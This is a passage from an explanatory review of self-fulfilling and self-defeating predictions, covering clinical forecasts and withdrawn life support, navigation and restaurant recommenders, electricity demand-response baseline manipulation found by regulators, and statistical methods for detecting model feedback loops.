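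This conclusion is weaker outside their simplified setting. The proof requires each group to have its own score, which is always true with two groups and a policy that separates them. Real models often give the same score to different kinds of patients, whose outcomes can then change in opposite directions. Suppose two kinds of patients each make up half of those with a 50% score. Without radiotherapy, survival falls to 30% in the first kind and rises to 70% in the second, because the side effects had been dangerous for them. If the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from all of these patients, 50% still survive. The calibration and the AUC are unchanged, although the new policy has harmed half of the patients and helped the other half. Calibration before and after deployment shows only that the average outcome at each score has stayed the same.

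The theorem also concerns exact calibration, which no hospital can verify. If doctors withdrew radiotherapy from only one in ten patients with fast-growing tumours, survival in that group would fall from 50% to 48%. An audit would need about 2,500 such patients to distinguish that drop from chance.

Even in the original two-group setting, calling the model "not useful" is too strong if outcomes other than survival matter. Suppose the hospital instead used the model to treat only patients at high risk of death, withdrawing radiotherapy from those with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would stay at 70% and the model would stay calibrated, but 100 patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them, which was the hospital's original aim.

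### How retraining makes the harm permanent

Refitting the tumour model to the new records would lower its prediction for fast-growing tumours from 50% to 30%. That is still too low for treatment, so 30% would survive the next year as well. The model would then be calibrated and performatively stable, and later audits would find nothing wrong with it. In the plant, refitting switched the alarm off and the failures returned, which put the evidence back into the records every other year. Patients with fast-growing tumours would continue to go untreated, so the evidence that treatment works would never return to the records.

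Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case from intensive care. ECMO is a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. It is scarce and often causes complications, so a hospital decides not to offer it to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. When developers recalibrate the model on these records, its prediction falls to 0%.

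The figures are invented, and the fall to exactly 0% assumes that nobody in this group survives without ECMO. If a few did, the exclusion would still continue as long as the figure stayed below 10%. Balcarcel and colleagues add that ECMO technology might improve over the same years. The hospital would not discover that these patients could now benefit, because none of them would receive ECMO.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. As with the repaired machines, this helps only if some cases did not follow the rule, which here means that doctors treated some patients despite a poor forecast.

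### Evidence from withdrawn life support

The best evidence on real patients concerns forecasts by doctors, not by AI models. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and staff often withdraw life support if tests point to severe brain damage. According to *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, almost all deaths from brain injury in one group of these patients came after withdrawal of care. Staff also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

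Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Staff had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, and unrecorded limits on treatment may have contributed. Three or four experts from a pool of 38 reviewed each case, and each estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

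| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts on the case did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

In the remaining 36.2% of cases, every expert put the chance below 1%. The experts therefore thought that most of these patients would have died anyway, but that a minority had a real chance.

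This is moderately strong evidence that some withdrawals bring about avoidable deaths, but weak evidence of how many. Nobody can check the estimates, because none of these patients received continued care. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and had learned to judge prognosis in hospitals where withdrawal is common. But when reviewers hid the outcomes of 30 patients who had in fact recovered, the experts gave each of them at least a 25% chance of recovery. Without such judgements, the records show very little. Elmer and colleagues calculate that the share of good outcomes would rise from 26% to 86% if every uncertain case counted as a possible recovery.

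A German study, however, suggests that doctors can correctly predict some poor outcomes even when life support continues. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. Doctors checked four warning signs, including absent eye reflexes and severely abnormal brain activity. Within 14 days, 16 patients had at least two of these signs, and none of them had a good outcome a year later. The paper cites studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal is rare or did not occur, that also found no false predictions of a poor outcome when two signs agreed. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected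 late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite poor findings.

These results make it unlikely that doctors' pessimism alone explains why patients with several bad signs die, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. With only 16 patients, the true recovery rate could be as high as about 20% even though none recovered. The treating teams also knew the test results, which could have influenced care after the fourth week.

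The two bodies of evidence largely concern different decisions. In the German study, single signs in the first week were much less reliable. Among patients who later recovered well, 17.2% of those tested had absent eye reflexes and 10.5% had severely abnormal brain activity. Fewer than a quarter of the patients with poor outcomes ever had two bad signs. Yet at the American centre, staff withdrew treatment for a poor neurological prognosis a median of 76 hours after arrest. The risk of a self-fulfilling prediction is therefore probably greatest when staff withdraw treatment early or on the basis of a single sign, and lowest when several tests agree in the second week.

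None of these studies tested an AI model. They show that people withhold care because of a forecast and that the resulting deaths can hide mistakes in the forecast. Whether a model would make this more common depends on how accurate it is and how much doctors defer to it.

### Whether clinicians would notice

People usually learn from mistakes because something shows them that they were wrong. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, argues that a self-fulfilling prediction gives no such signal. Even experienced doctors may therefore not notice that patients are dying unnecessarily. Mertens compares two patients who die after doctors withdraw life support. One would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how the patient died, which Mertens calls *operative* self-fulfilment. The other would have recovered, so the prediction changed the outcome itself, which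 Mertens calls *transformative*. Both charts show a poor prognosis followed by death, and nobody can tell afterwards which patient would have recovered.

Experience can then make judgement worse. Elmer and colleagues point out that clinicians learn by adjusting to feedback, and each death after withdrawal seems to confirm the pessimism that led to it. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on severe brain injury, cites research in which physicians tended to be too pessimistic about prognosis.

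Mistaken forecasts are sometimes discovered. Mertens mentions the possibility that a patient starts breathing after doctors remove the ventilator, and *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* refers to documented cases in which staff delayed withdrawal for organ donation and the patients recovered well. Such cases prove that a forecast can be wrong, but they are too unusual to show how often forecasts are wrong.

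The objection is more convincing for whole hospitals and for treatments with large effects. In the tumour example, a hospital with 200 fast-growing cases a year would see survivors fall from about 100 to 60, which somebody should notice. A doctor with 20 such cases would see a fall from about 10 to 6, but even if nothing had changed, chance would produce 6 or fewer survivors about one year in 17.

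Knowing about the problem does not solve it either. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that simply warning clinicians about bias is ineffective. Mertens adds that a doctor who understands the risk may still decide to withdraw treatment, because continuing it can burden the patient and use resources that others need.

### When withholding treatment is right

Some treatments are futile, and a model that helps doctors avoid them benefits patients. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma whose family and doctors agree to withdraw life support after tests suggest severe brain damage. According to the paper, this can be a highly reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody could learn from the mistake.

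The objection justifies withholding treatment that would not help, but a poor prognosis does not show that treatment would be useless. In the tumour example, patients with a 70% chance of survival gain nothing from radiotherapy, while for those with a 50% chance it raises the chance by 20 percentage points. A rule based on predicted survival selects the wrong group for radiotherapy even though every prediction is accurate for the old policy. Balcarcel and colleagues make the same point about ECMO, which may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, yet help a stem-cell transplant patient whose risk of death is also high.

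Doctors and families may also stop treatment for reasons unrelated to whether it prolongs life. Elmer and colleagues do not judge the individual withdrawals they studied, and they accept that a family can properly choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, for example if the patient would not have wanted to live with severe disability. But a family told there is a 10% chance of recovery faces a different choice from one told there is no chance, and records shaped by earlier withdrawals can make a patient with a 10% chance appear to have none.

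## How people's responses set the strength of the loop

A prediction can defeat or fulfil itself only to the extent that people act on it. Suppose a flagged case has a risk *p* if nobody acts. Staff act on a share *c* of the flagged cases, which is their *compliance*, and acting prevents a share *e* of the bad outcomes. If staff choose cases without regard to risk, the observed rate is

*p*(1 − *c·e*).

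For the plant's flagged machines, *p* was 50%, *e* was 80% and the alarm threshold was 20%.

| Compliance | Failure rate among flagged machines | Alarm after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Stays on |
| 50% | 30% | Stays on |
| 75% | 20% | At the threshold |
| 90% | 14% | Off |
| 100% | 10% | Off |

The rate drops below 20% only when compliance exceeds 75%. Effectiveness matters just as much as compliance because the formula depends only on their product, *c·e*, which has to exceed 60% here. If repairs prevented only half of the failures, the alarm would stay on even at full compliance, because the rate would still be 25%.

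The same formula covers self-fulfilling predictions if *e* is negative. In the tumour example, withdrawing radiotherapy raised deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours from 50% to 70%, so *e* is −40%. If doctors withdrew it from only half of these patients, 60% would die. The sensitivity ε in the formal theory depends on compliance too. If doctors ignored every second forecast in the hypotension example, ε would fall from 0.75 to about 0.38.

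The formula no longer holds if staff have information the model lacks, like the doctors who recognised frail patients at a glance. Suppose half of the flagged machines have an 80% risk of failure and the other half a 20% risk. If staff can hear which machines are high-risk and repair only those, 18% of the flagged machines fail instead of 30%, and retraining at 50% compliance switches the alarm off. If they repair only the low-risk half, 42% fail.

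### What a doctor infers from a prediction

Whether people act on a prediction depends partly on what they already believe. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. A doctor who thinks the model was trained on patients who had minimal treatment has a reason to treat heavily, while one who thinks those patients had the heaviest treatment has a reason to choose palliative care and spare the patient the side effects.

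Their framework concerns models that predict an outcome without using the treatment as an input. The doctor knows the type of model, its inputs and the number of patients in the training data, but can't see the data. The doctor begins with uncertain beliefs about what those patients were like, how they were treated, what else affected their outcomes and how well the treatment works. The decision then takes two steps:

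1. The doctor sees the new patient's features and the prediction, and revises all these beliefs together by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to explanations that made the prediction likely.
2. The doctor uses the revised beliefs to estimate how much the patient would gain from more treatment, and gives it if the expected gain is above a threshold.

In the main simulation, survival in months is 12 − 0.1 × body weight + effect × dose, plus noise. The doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units of chemotherapy, and gives 20 if the extra ten units are expected to add more than five months. They add ten months, because the true effect is one month per unit.

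Past patients who weighed 80 kilograms received 12 units on average, so an accurate model predicts that a new patient of the same weight will survive 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. The doctor knows everything in the survival formula except the drug's effect, and can work out that the drug accounts for 12 of those months. Dividing those 12 months by the past patients' average dose gives the effect per unit.

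A doctor who correctly believes the average dose was 12 units calculates a gain of one month per unit and gives the higher dose. A doctor who is sure it was 30 units calculates 0.4 months per unit, expects only four months from the extra ten units, and gives the lower dose, so the patient loses ten months. If this second doctor had started with the right belief about the drug and had never seen the prediction, the patient would have received the higher dose.

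Nyberg and colleagues varied one of the doctor's beliefs at a time and ran 50 simulations for each setting, allowing the doctor some uncertainty about past doses. When only the belief about the drug's effect was wrong, the prediction corrected it and outcomes improved, but when only the belief about past treatment was wrong, the prediction could make outcomes worse than no decision support. Errors about the other influences on survival had to be extreme to change a decision. When the model was badly specified, moderate errors about the body weight of past patients could also cause harm.

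Neither better calibration nor better reasoning would prevent this, because the prediction of 16 months was accurate and the simulated doctor already reasons perfectly from a false belief. Nyberg and colleagues recommend documenting how patients in the training data were treated and training users accordingly. They also propose asking clinicians about their beliefs before deployment and simulating the decisions those beliefs would lead to.

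They acknowledge that real people do not update their beliefs so neatly, and their data are synthetic. The framework covers only one prediction, but the same arithmetic suggests what retraining could do. If doctors gave everyone 10 units, a retrained model would predict 14 months for the 80-kilogram patient. A doctor who still believed that past patients had received 30 units would then infer an effect of only 0.33 months per unit and be even less inclined to raise the dose.

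### How an experiment changes the people in it

A hospital could try to measure compliance in a trial, but the trial's design may affect how people respond. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine this using an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with risk scores meant to help a judge decide whether to release people before trial. The judge saw the scores only for even-numbered cases, and the analysis assumed that seeing a score in one case did not affect decisions in others.

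Raji and Liu define *responsiveness* as the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from what the judge would otherwise have decided. The agreement rate is higher, because it also counts recommendations that match what the judge would have decided anyway.

They model several ways in which earlier cases could change responsiveness:

- Under *treatment exposure*, judges who see recommendations more often rely on them more, because people prefer to decide all their cases in the same way.
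- Under *capacity constraint*, judges respond less as they see more high-risk warnings, because they can act on only so many.
- Under *low trust*, judges respond less as they see the software make more mistakes.

Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 30 percentage points, and that a judge's responsiveness is 50% plus 40% times the share of their cases that come with a score. If two judges each see scores in half of their cases, their responsiveness is 70% and the measured effect is 21 points. If one judge sees scores in every case and the other in none, the first judge's responsiveness is 90% and the measured effect is 27 points. The second design gives a result closer to the effect of adopting the software for all of the court's cases.

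Capacity limits have the opposite effect. Suppose instead that responsiveness is 50% minus 40% times the share of cases in which the judge sees a high-risk warning, and that half of all scores are high. The measured effect is then 12 points in the design that splits each judge's cases and 9 points in the design that separates the judges.

The difference could determine whether a feedback loop keeps running. If the plant's engineers responded like the judges in the exposure example, compliance would be 70% in a pilot that showed them half of the alarms. The failure rate would be 22%, and the alarm would stay on after retraining. After a full launch, compliance would rise to 90% and the failure rate would fall to 14%, so retraining would switch the alarm off.

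Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate judges who followed their behavioural rules. Changing how the scores were distributed among judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. These results show how much this design choice could matter if judges follow the assumed rules, but they don't test whether real judges do.

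The researchers who ran the Dane County trial looked for influence between cases and found none that was statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test compared different orderings of the cases while keeping the share with scores the same, so it could not detect a judge who had become less responsive because half of the scores were missing. Their objection weakens the evidence against such an effect but is not evidence for it. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, since some studies they cite find that overloaded people rely on software more.

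### Two roads and one app

A navigation app measures traffic through drivers' phones, and the drivers who follow the app determine what the phones measure next. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel into a city each morning by road A or road B. Each road takes ten minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and roadworks add eight minutes on A. Without an app, drivers split evenly, so A takes 28 minutes and B takes 20. An app reports that B is faster and sends all its followers there, while everyone else still splits evenly.

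| Drivers who follow the app | Cars on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 28 | 20 | 24.0 |
| 20% | 600 | 26 | 22 | 23.6 |
| 40% | 700 | 24 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 900 | 20 | 28 | 27.2 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 18 | 30 | 30.0 |

If 20% follow the recommendation, the app slightly reduces the average journey time. At 40%, the benefit is gone, and above that the recommendation makes its own forecast false. At 80%, phone data show that A is now faster, so the next day the app sends its followers back to A. A then takes 36 minutes and B takes 12, and the recommendation switches again. At 100%, there are no phones on A, so the app has no current reading for the road it should recommend.

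The app could avoid this by splitting its followers between the two roads. If 80% of drivers follow its advice, sending 600 followers to B and 200 to A would make both roads take 24 minutes, and a published forecast of 24 minutes would be correct. To choose this split, the company has to know how many drivers will follow the advice.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, found a similar pattern when they simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS data, road networks and routes from leading navigation services. As more drivers followed the services, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. When all drivers followed them, route diversity was up to 14% lower than when none did. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at low adoption, but the benefit shrank, and in some cases reversed, beyond a level that depended on the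 city and the service. The study did not measure real traffic before and after an app arrived.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring the human response directly. If *m* of the *n* drivers in a trial change their route because of the predictions, the *performative response rate* is *m*/*n*. They use this rate to calculate an upper limit on a model's error when a company tests an app on selected drivers in San Francisco and then releases it to the whole Bay Area. Their results show a trade-off in which the more a model's predictions change people's behaviour, the less reliably developers can generalise from a sample.

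Predicting the strength of the loop also requires knowing how travel time rises with traffic, not just the response rate. Suppose a trial includes 20 drivers on the two roads above. Ten would have taken B anyway and ten switch to it, so the response rate is 50%. B then takes 20.2 minutes, very close to the forecast of 20. At full release the response rate is still 50%, but B takes 30 minutes.

### Restaurants that drop out of the data

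Crowds can also change which places a model keeps learning about. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area from phone location data and used software to choose where each resident ate. The software recommended 20 places within a realistic distance and stopped recommending any place that reached 1.5 times its usual weekly visits.

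The simulation covered about three years. Every week, Weng and colleagues retrained the software on the previous four months of visits, including those it had prompted. A restaurant with no visits in that period disappeared from the training data, so the software stopped recommending it. For comparison, they ran each algorithm again without retraining it after the start.

They tested four algorithms. UR-POI ranks places by how often the resident has already visited them. ItemKNN looks for places with similar visitors, UserKNN looks for residents with similar habits, and Markov uses everyone's typical next stop. The results for Boston were:

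| Algorithm | Accuracy on past visits | Income segregation | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| ItemKNN | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| UserKNN | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Markov | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

An "unvisited" venue is one that no simulated resident visited in the previous three months. Across the four areas, 21% to 71% of venues were unvisited with retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. For UR-POI in Boston, retraining accounted for 30.7 of the 45.8 percentage points lost, or 67%. Retraining's share of the loss was between 55% and 75% for every algorithm in every area. The losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that already had few visits.

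The segregation score measures how unevenly a person's time is spread across the income groups of the people around them. If τ₁ to τ₄ are the shares of that time for the four income quarters, the score is

⅔ × (|τ₁ − ¼| + |τ₂ − ¼| + |τ₃ − ¼| + |τ₄ − ¼|).

The segregation score is 0 for someone who meets an even mix of groups and 1 for someone who meets only one group. Residents' real visits in Boston gave an average of 0.291. UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm in all four areas, left people 15% to 21% more segregated than their real visits did, and retraining caused about three quarters of that increase. People often return to familiar places, so an algorithm that recommends those places scores well when tested on past visits. In the simulation, it also kept residents among the same people.

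Retraining does not always increase segregation. It reduced segregation under UserKNN and Markov because these algorithms sent people from different backgrounds to the same popular places, but many other venues lost all their simulated visitors. Choosing randomly among the places within reach left only 3% of venues unvisited in Boston and gave the lowest segregation, so distance and capacity limits alone do not explain why venues lost all their visitors.

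The main reason for caution about these figures is that residents in the main simulation follow the advice on every food trip. When Weng and colleagues lowered adoption to between 25% and 75% in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited under every algorithm, but the order of the algorithms by segregation stayed the same. A resident who ignores the app makes the trip recorded in the original data, which can keep a restaurant in the training set. Residents' crime reports had a similar effect in the policing model, where data from outside the loop prevented a complete runaway.

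A venue that lost all its simulated visits would not necessarily close, because the simulation covered only a sample of each area's population. Most of the algorithms were simple, and a company could change how they rank places. When Weng and colleagues boosted less popular venues in Boston, the share of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%, while accuracy fell by less than 15%.

### Customers who prepare for the meter

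Drivers and diners respond to advice without trying to influence the model. People who know how a system measures them may change their behaviour for that purpose. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules in this situation. In its usual form, a person with features *x* can change them to *x*′ at some cost, and chooses the *x*′ that maximises

benefit(*x*′) − cost(*x*, *x*′).

Rodemann and colleagues note that this assumes people respond optimally to known costs. That is often too strong an assumption for patients or drivers, but it suits a company that can compare the cost of changing a meter reading with the payment it will bring.

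Electricity markets have well-documented cases. In a *demand-response* programme, a grid operator pays customers to use less power at busy times. The operator cannot observe what a customer would have used otherwise, so it estimates a *baseline* from earlier meter readings and pays for the difference between the baseline and actual use. The baselines in these cases were simple averages, not AI models, but each was a prediction based on data the customer could influence.

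*Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, describes the New England rules of 2007. A new customer's baseline was its average use in each hour over five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut use. This protected honest customers, whose reductions would otherwise have lowered their own baselines, but it also let a customer whose offers the operator accepted every day keep its first baseline indefinitely.

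Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, normally drew about 16 megawatts from the grid and generated the rest itself. During its five baseline days, it turned down its generator in programme hours and drew about 19 megawatts. The extra power cost about $10,000. Lincoln then returned to normal operation and offered a reduction almost every working day, usually at the lowest permitted price, so the operator nearly always accepted. The operator paid about $5,000 for the first day. By February 2008, Lincoln had received $379,016 for reductions that FERC found it had never made. The company later agreed to a $5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016).

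Another Maine mill, Rumford Paper, did the same on a larger scale. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) records that Rumford cut its own generation by 30 to 40 megawatts during the baseline days, at a cost of $120,000, and then received about $2.8 million over six months. Rumford admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. At both mills, the reading changed much more than the state, because each mill drew more power from the grid without needing more power to make paper.

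The industrial gas company Linde also changed its actual consumption. Its grid operator, MISO, calculated the baseline from certain days in the previous 45 and normally excluded days with accepted offers. Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set its baseline for the next 38. From 2020, it ran some equipment only to raise the baseline and released the gases it produced into the air, as FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes. Linde agreed to give up $48.5 million in revenue and pay a $10.5 million penalty, again without admitting or denying the alleged violations.

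A shorter baseline period does not remove the incentive. One method used by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, compared a customer's electricity use during an event with its use in the two hours before. In September 2010, PJM announced an emergency event two hours ahead, and staff at Baltimore's Camden Yards baseball park turned on the stadium lights although the home team had no game that day. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, the company that managed the stadium's participation, found that Enerwise had told staff the year before to use more electricity before events. Witnesses reported the lights, and PJM noticed the irregular readings in time to prevent any payment based on them.

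Operators can also require customers to prove that they can cut their use. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) describes stricter tests for MISO's 2026/2027 planning year. A test can expose a customer that cannot reduce its use, but it still needs a starting level that the customer cannot easily inflate. Enerwise had the stadium raise its consumption before a PJM test in August 2009 too, which made the measured reduction larger than the real one.

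## Telling feedback from other drift

Software that monitors a deployed model usually includes a *drift alarm*, which compares recent data with older data and warns when they differ. Outcomes often arrive late or never, so many organisations apply drift alarms to the readings alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. The same shift can come from a change in the population, a fault in the software that prepares the data, or feedback from the model's own recommendations.

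In the hypotension example, a drift alarm would detect that the rate fell from 34% to 13%, but it would not show that an unrelated guideline caused 9 points of the drop and the model caused 12.

A drift alarm can also miss feedback. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two common alarms on simulated data in which certain predictions made similar cases more frequent. DDM, which reacts only when a model's error rate rises, never detected the feedback, because this kind of loop need not increase errors and sometimes reduces them. ADWIN, which tracks the features, detected all but the weakest feedback when the deployed model was driving the loop. However, it reacts in the same way to any other drift. Neither kind of alarm can find a loop that has already settled, as in the hospital that no longer treats fast-growing tumours, because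 the data have stopped changing.

Teams usually respond to a drift alarm by retraining the model. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) argues that updating a model on each new batch of data may not work when the model's own predictions cause the drift. It proposes a neural network that relies on features common to the original and the altered data. Such a network may withstand feedback, but a hospital using it would still not know whether feedback was occurring.

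### Random changes to the advice

Changing some recommendations at random, as with the coin toss in the heating example, separates feedback from other drift. If outcomes for patients whose recommendation changed differ from those for the other patients by more than chance would explain, the recommendation caused the difference.

Suppose the hospital withholds the alarm from a random half of the patients with the risky reading, and 25% of patients without an alarm develop hypotension, compared with 13% of those with one. The guideline affects both halves equally, so the 12-point difference is the part of the fall that the alarm caused. Detecting it reliably takes about 167 patients in each half.

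### Small noise in the predictions

Withholding predictions is impractical in some systems because other software depends on them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes adding a little random noise to the predictions instead. The method is meant for large systems in which many models feed one another and nobody knows every route feedback could take. In the paper's example, a search engine's classifier learns that results with many clicks are likely to be news. The search engine features those results, which brings them more clicks and makes them look even more like news to the classifier.

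They define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if nobody had received its predictions. The method has four steps:

1. Compute each prediction as usual, add a small random amount, and publish the sum.
2. In the next period, record the model's new prediction for the same case.
3. Estimate from the old prediction what the new one would normally be, and subtract that estimate.
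4. Regress what remains on the noise added in step 1. A slope other than zero indicates feedback.

The standard error of the slope is roughly

*s* / (σ√*n*),

where *s* is the variation left after step 3, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *n* is the number of cases. Suppose a pump's risk score varies by 10 points from week to week, the plant adds noise of 1 point, and each extra point lowers the next score by 0.3 because engineers respond to it. With 10,000 scores the standard error is 0.1, small enough to detect the effect. If the old score predicts the new one well enough to halve the unexplained variation, 2,500 scores suffice.

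To measure nonlinear feedback, Wager and colleagues fit a curve, assuming that feedback adds an amount that depends only on the last published prediction. They tested this on a classifier from a working search engine, but they simulated the feedback and did not add noise to the live system. They used half of about 100,000 logged cases to fit the classifier and applied half a dozen artificial feedback rules to the rest. One kind of rule raised a feature in the next period if it was already high and the published prediction was positive. These rules violated the method's assumption, yet the estimated curve roughly matched the true one, although the researchers had specified where to expect a jump. The test shows that the method can detect feedback of a realistic size, but it does not show whether the search engine had any.

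The method cannot detect feedback that shifts every later prediction by the same amount. It also detects little when staff respond only to an alarm, because small noise then changes their behaviour only for cases near the threshold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the method measures effects on later predictions, and that one can't infer effects on outcomes from these. For example, a warning might save a patient who leaves hospital before the model computes another score, and the method would miss that benefit.

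### A checkerboard of forced predictions

Gower-Winter and colleagues developed a method for a different effect, in which predictions change the kinds of cases that arrive. For example, approving a certain type of loan may attract more applicants of that type. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, temporarily replaces the model's yes-or-no predictions with a fixed pattern:

1. Divide the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. Predict "yes" in every other band and "no" in the rest.
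2. After a set number of cases, called a trial, swap the two predictions. Repeat for many trials.
3. Compare the first and last cases of each trial. For each class, calculate how the density of correctly predicted cases changed, and do the same for incorrectly predicted ones.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

If approvals attract similar applicants, a band gains cases while its prediction is "yes" and stops gaining them after the swap. An outside trend would rarely follow the same schedule. The method assumes that feedback appears within a trial, that it brings in cases close enough to the original to fall in the same band, and that outside changes are not too frequent. If a cluster of cases drifts from one band to the next during a trial, the method can report false feedback or miss real feedback.

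Gower-Winter and colleagues ran most tests 50 times with 100,000 simulated cases each. When predictions made similar cases rarer, the method detected strong feedback in every run, feedback a tenth as strong in half the runs, and feedback a hundredth as strong in 4%. When there was no feedback, it reported some in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. At the 1% significance level they used, only about 1% of those runs should have given false alarms, so in some settings the test was much less reliable than it appeared, though they call the rate low.

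Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial feedback to three real data sets. Their method detected it nearly perfectly in the drinking water and loan data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely on the credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were positive. Machine failures can be similarly rare. Nobody has yet tested the method on real feedback, because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no data set established to contain it.

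Sharing the work with the deployed model makes detection harder. The detection rate fell noticeably even when a simple threshold model handled just a quarter of the cases, because that model quickly drove the population to a settled state.

### Coin-toss predictions and the number of cases

Gower-Winter and Krempl test directly whether a prediction changes its outcome. Their method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, can be used before a model exists, while developers are still collecting data:

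1. For each case, toss a coin to decide whether to issue the prediction "yes" or "no".
2. Wait for the outcome.
3. Compare the outcome rates of the two groups with a chi-squared test, and report feedback if the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The method assumes that predictions have a similar effect on all cases. If a warning helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, the effects cancel out in the overall rate and the test detects no feedback. A negative result therefore does not rule out feedback, though a positive one is evidence of it. Late or wrongly recorded outcomes can also distort the result.

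The number of cases depends mostly on the size of the effect. To detect a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at 5% significance with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), each group needs

*N* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates.

| Rate without a warning | Rate with a warning | Cases per group |
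|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 |
| 50% | 30% | 93 |
| 50% | 41% | 480 |
| 12% | 10% | 3,800 |

The first row is the plant with 1,000 machines, where repairs prevented 80% of failures in the flagged group. The second row is the same plant when staff act on half of the warnings. The third row has a relative reduction about the size of the one reported for prompt responses to the TREWS sepsis alerts.

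Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a simpler formula, which gives about 10 cases per group for the first row and 1,880 for the last. It does not account for statistical power, so with groups of that size a real effect would reach significance only about half the time.

For any fixed number of cases, some differences between rates are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of rates where this happens *regions of indistinguishability*. The plant flags 100 machines a year, or 50 per group, so within a year it could detect the effect in the first row but could not reliably detect the one in the second. Detecting the effect in the last row would take more than 75 years.

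They also applied the test to data from a Japanese fashion website, ZOZOTOWN, which had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated left or right position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (*p* = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section (*p* = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. Because a position on a page is not a forecast, the study is better evidence that small effects are hard to detect than that predictions cause feedback.

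### Comparisons without randomising

A **staggered roll-out** allows a comparison between places that already have a model and places still waiting for it. Suppose half of a hospital's wards install the hypotension software in January and the rest in July. By June the rate has fallen from 34% to 13% on the early wards and from 34% to 25% on the others, where only the guideline has changed. The rate has again fallen 12 points more with the software. This comparison assumes that the early wards would otherwise have followed the same trend as the late ones. That would be false if the hospital started with its keenest staff, who would also have adopted the guideline faster. Choosing the order of installation at random avoids this problem.

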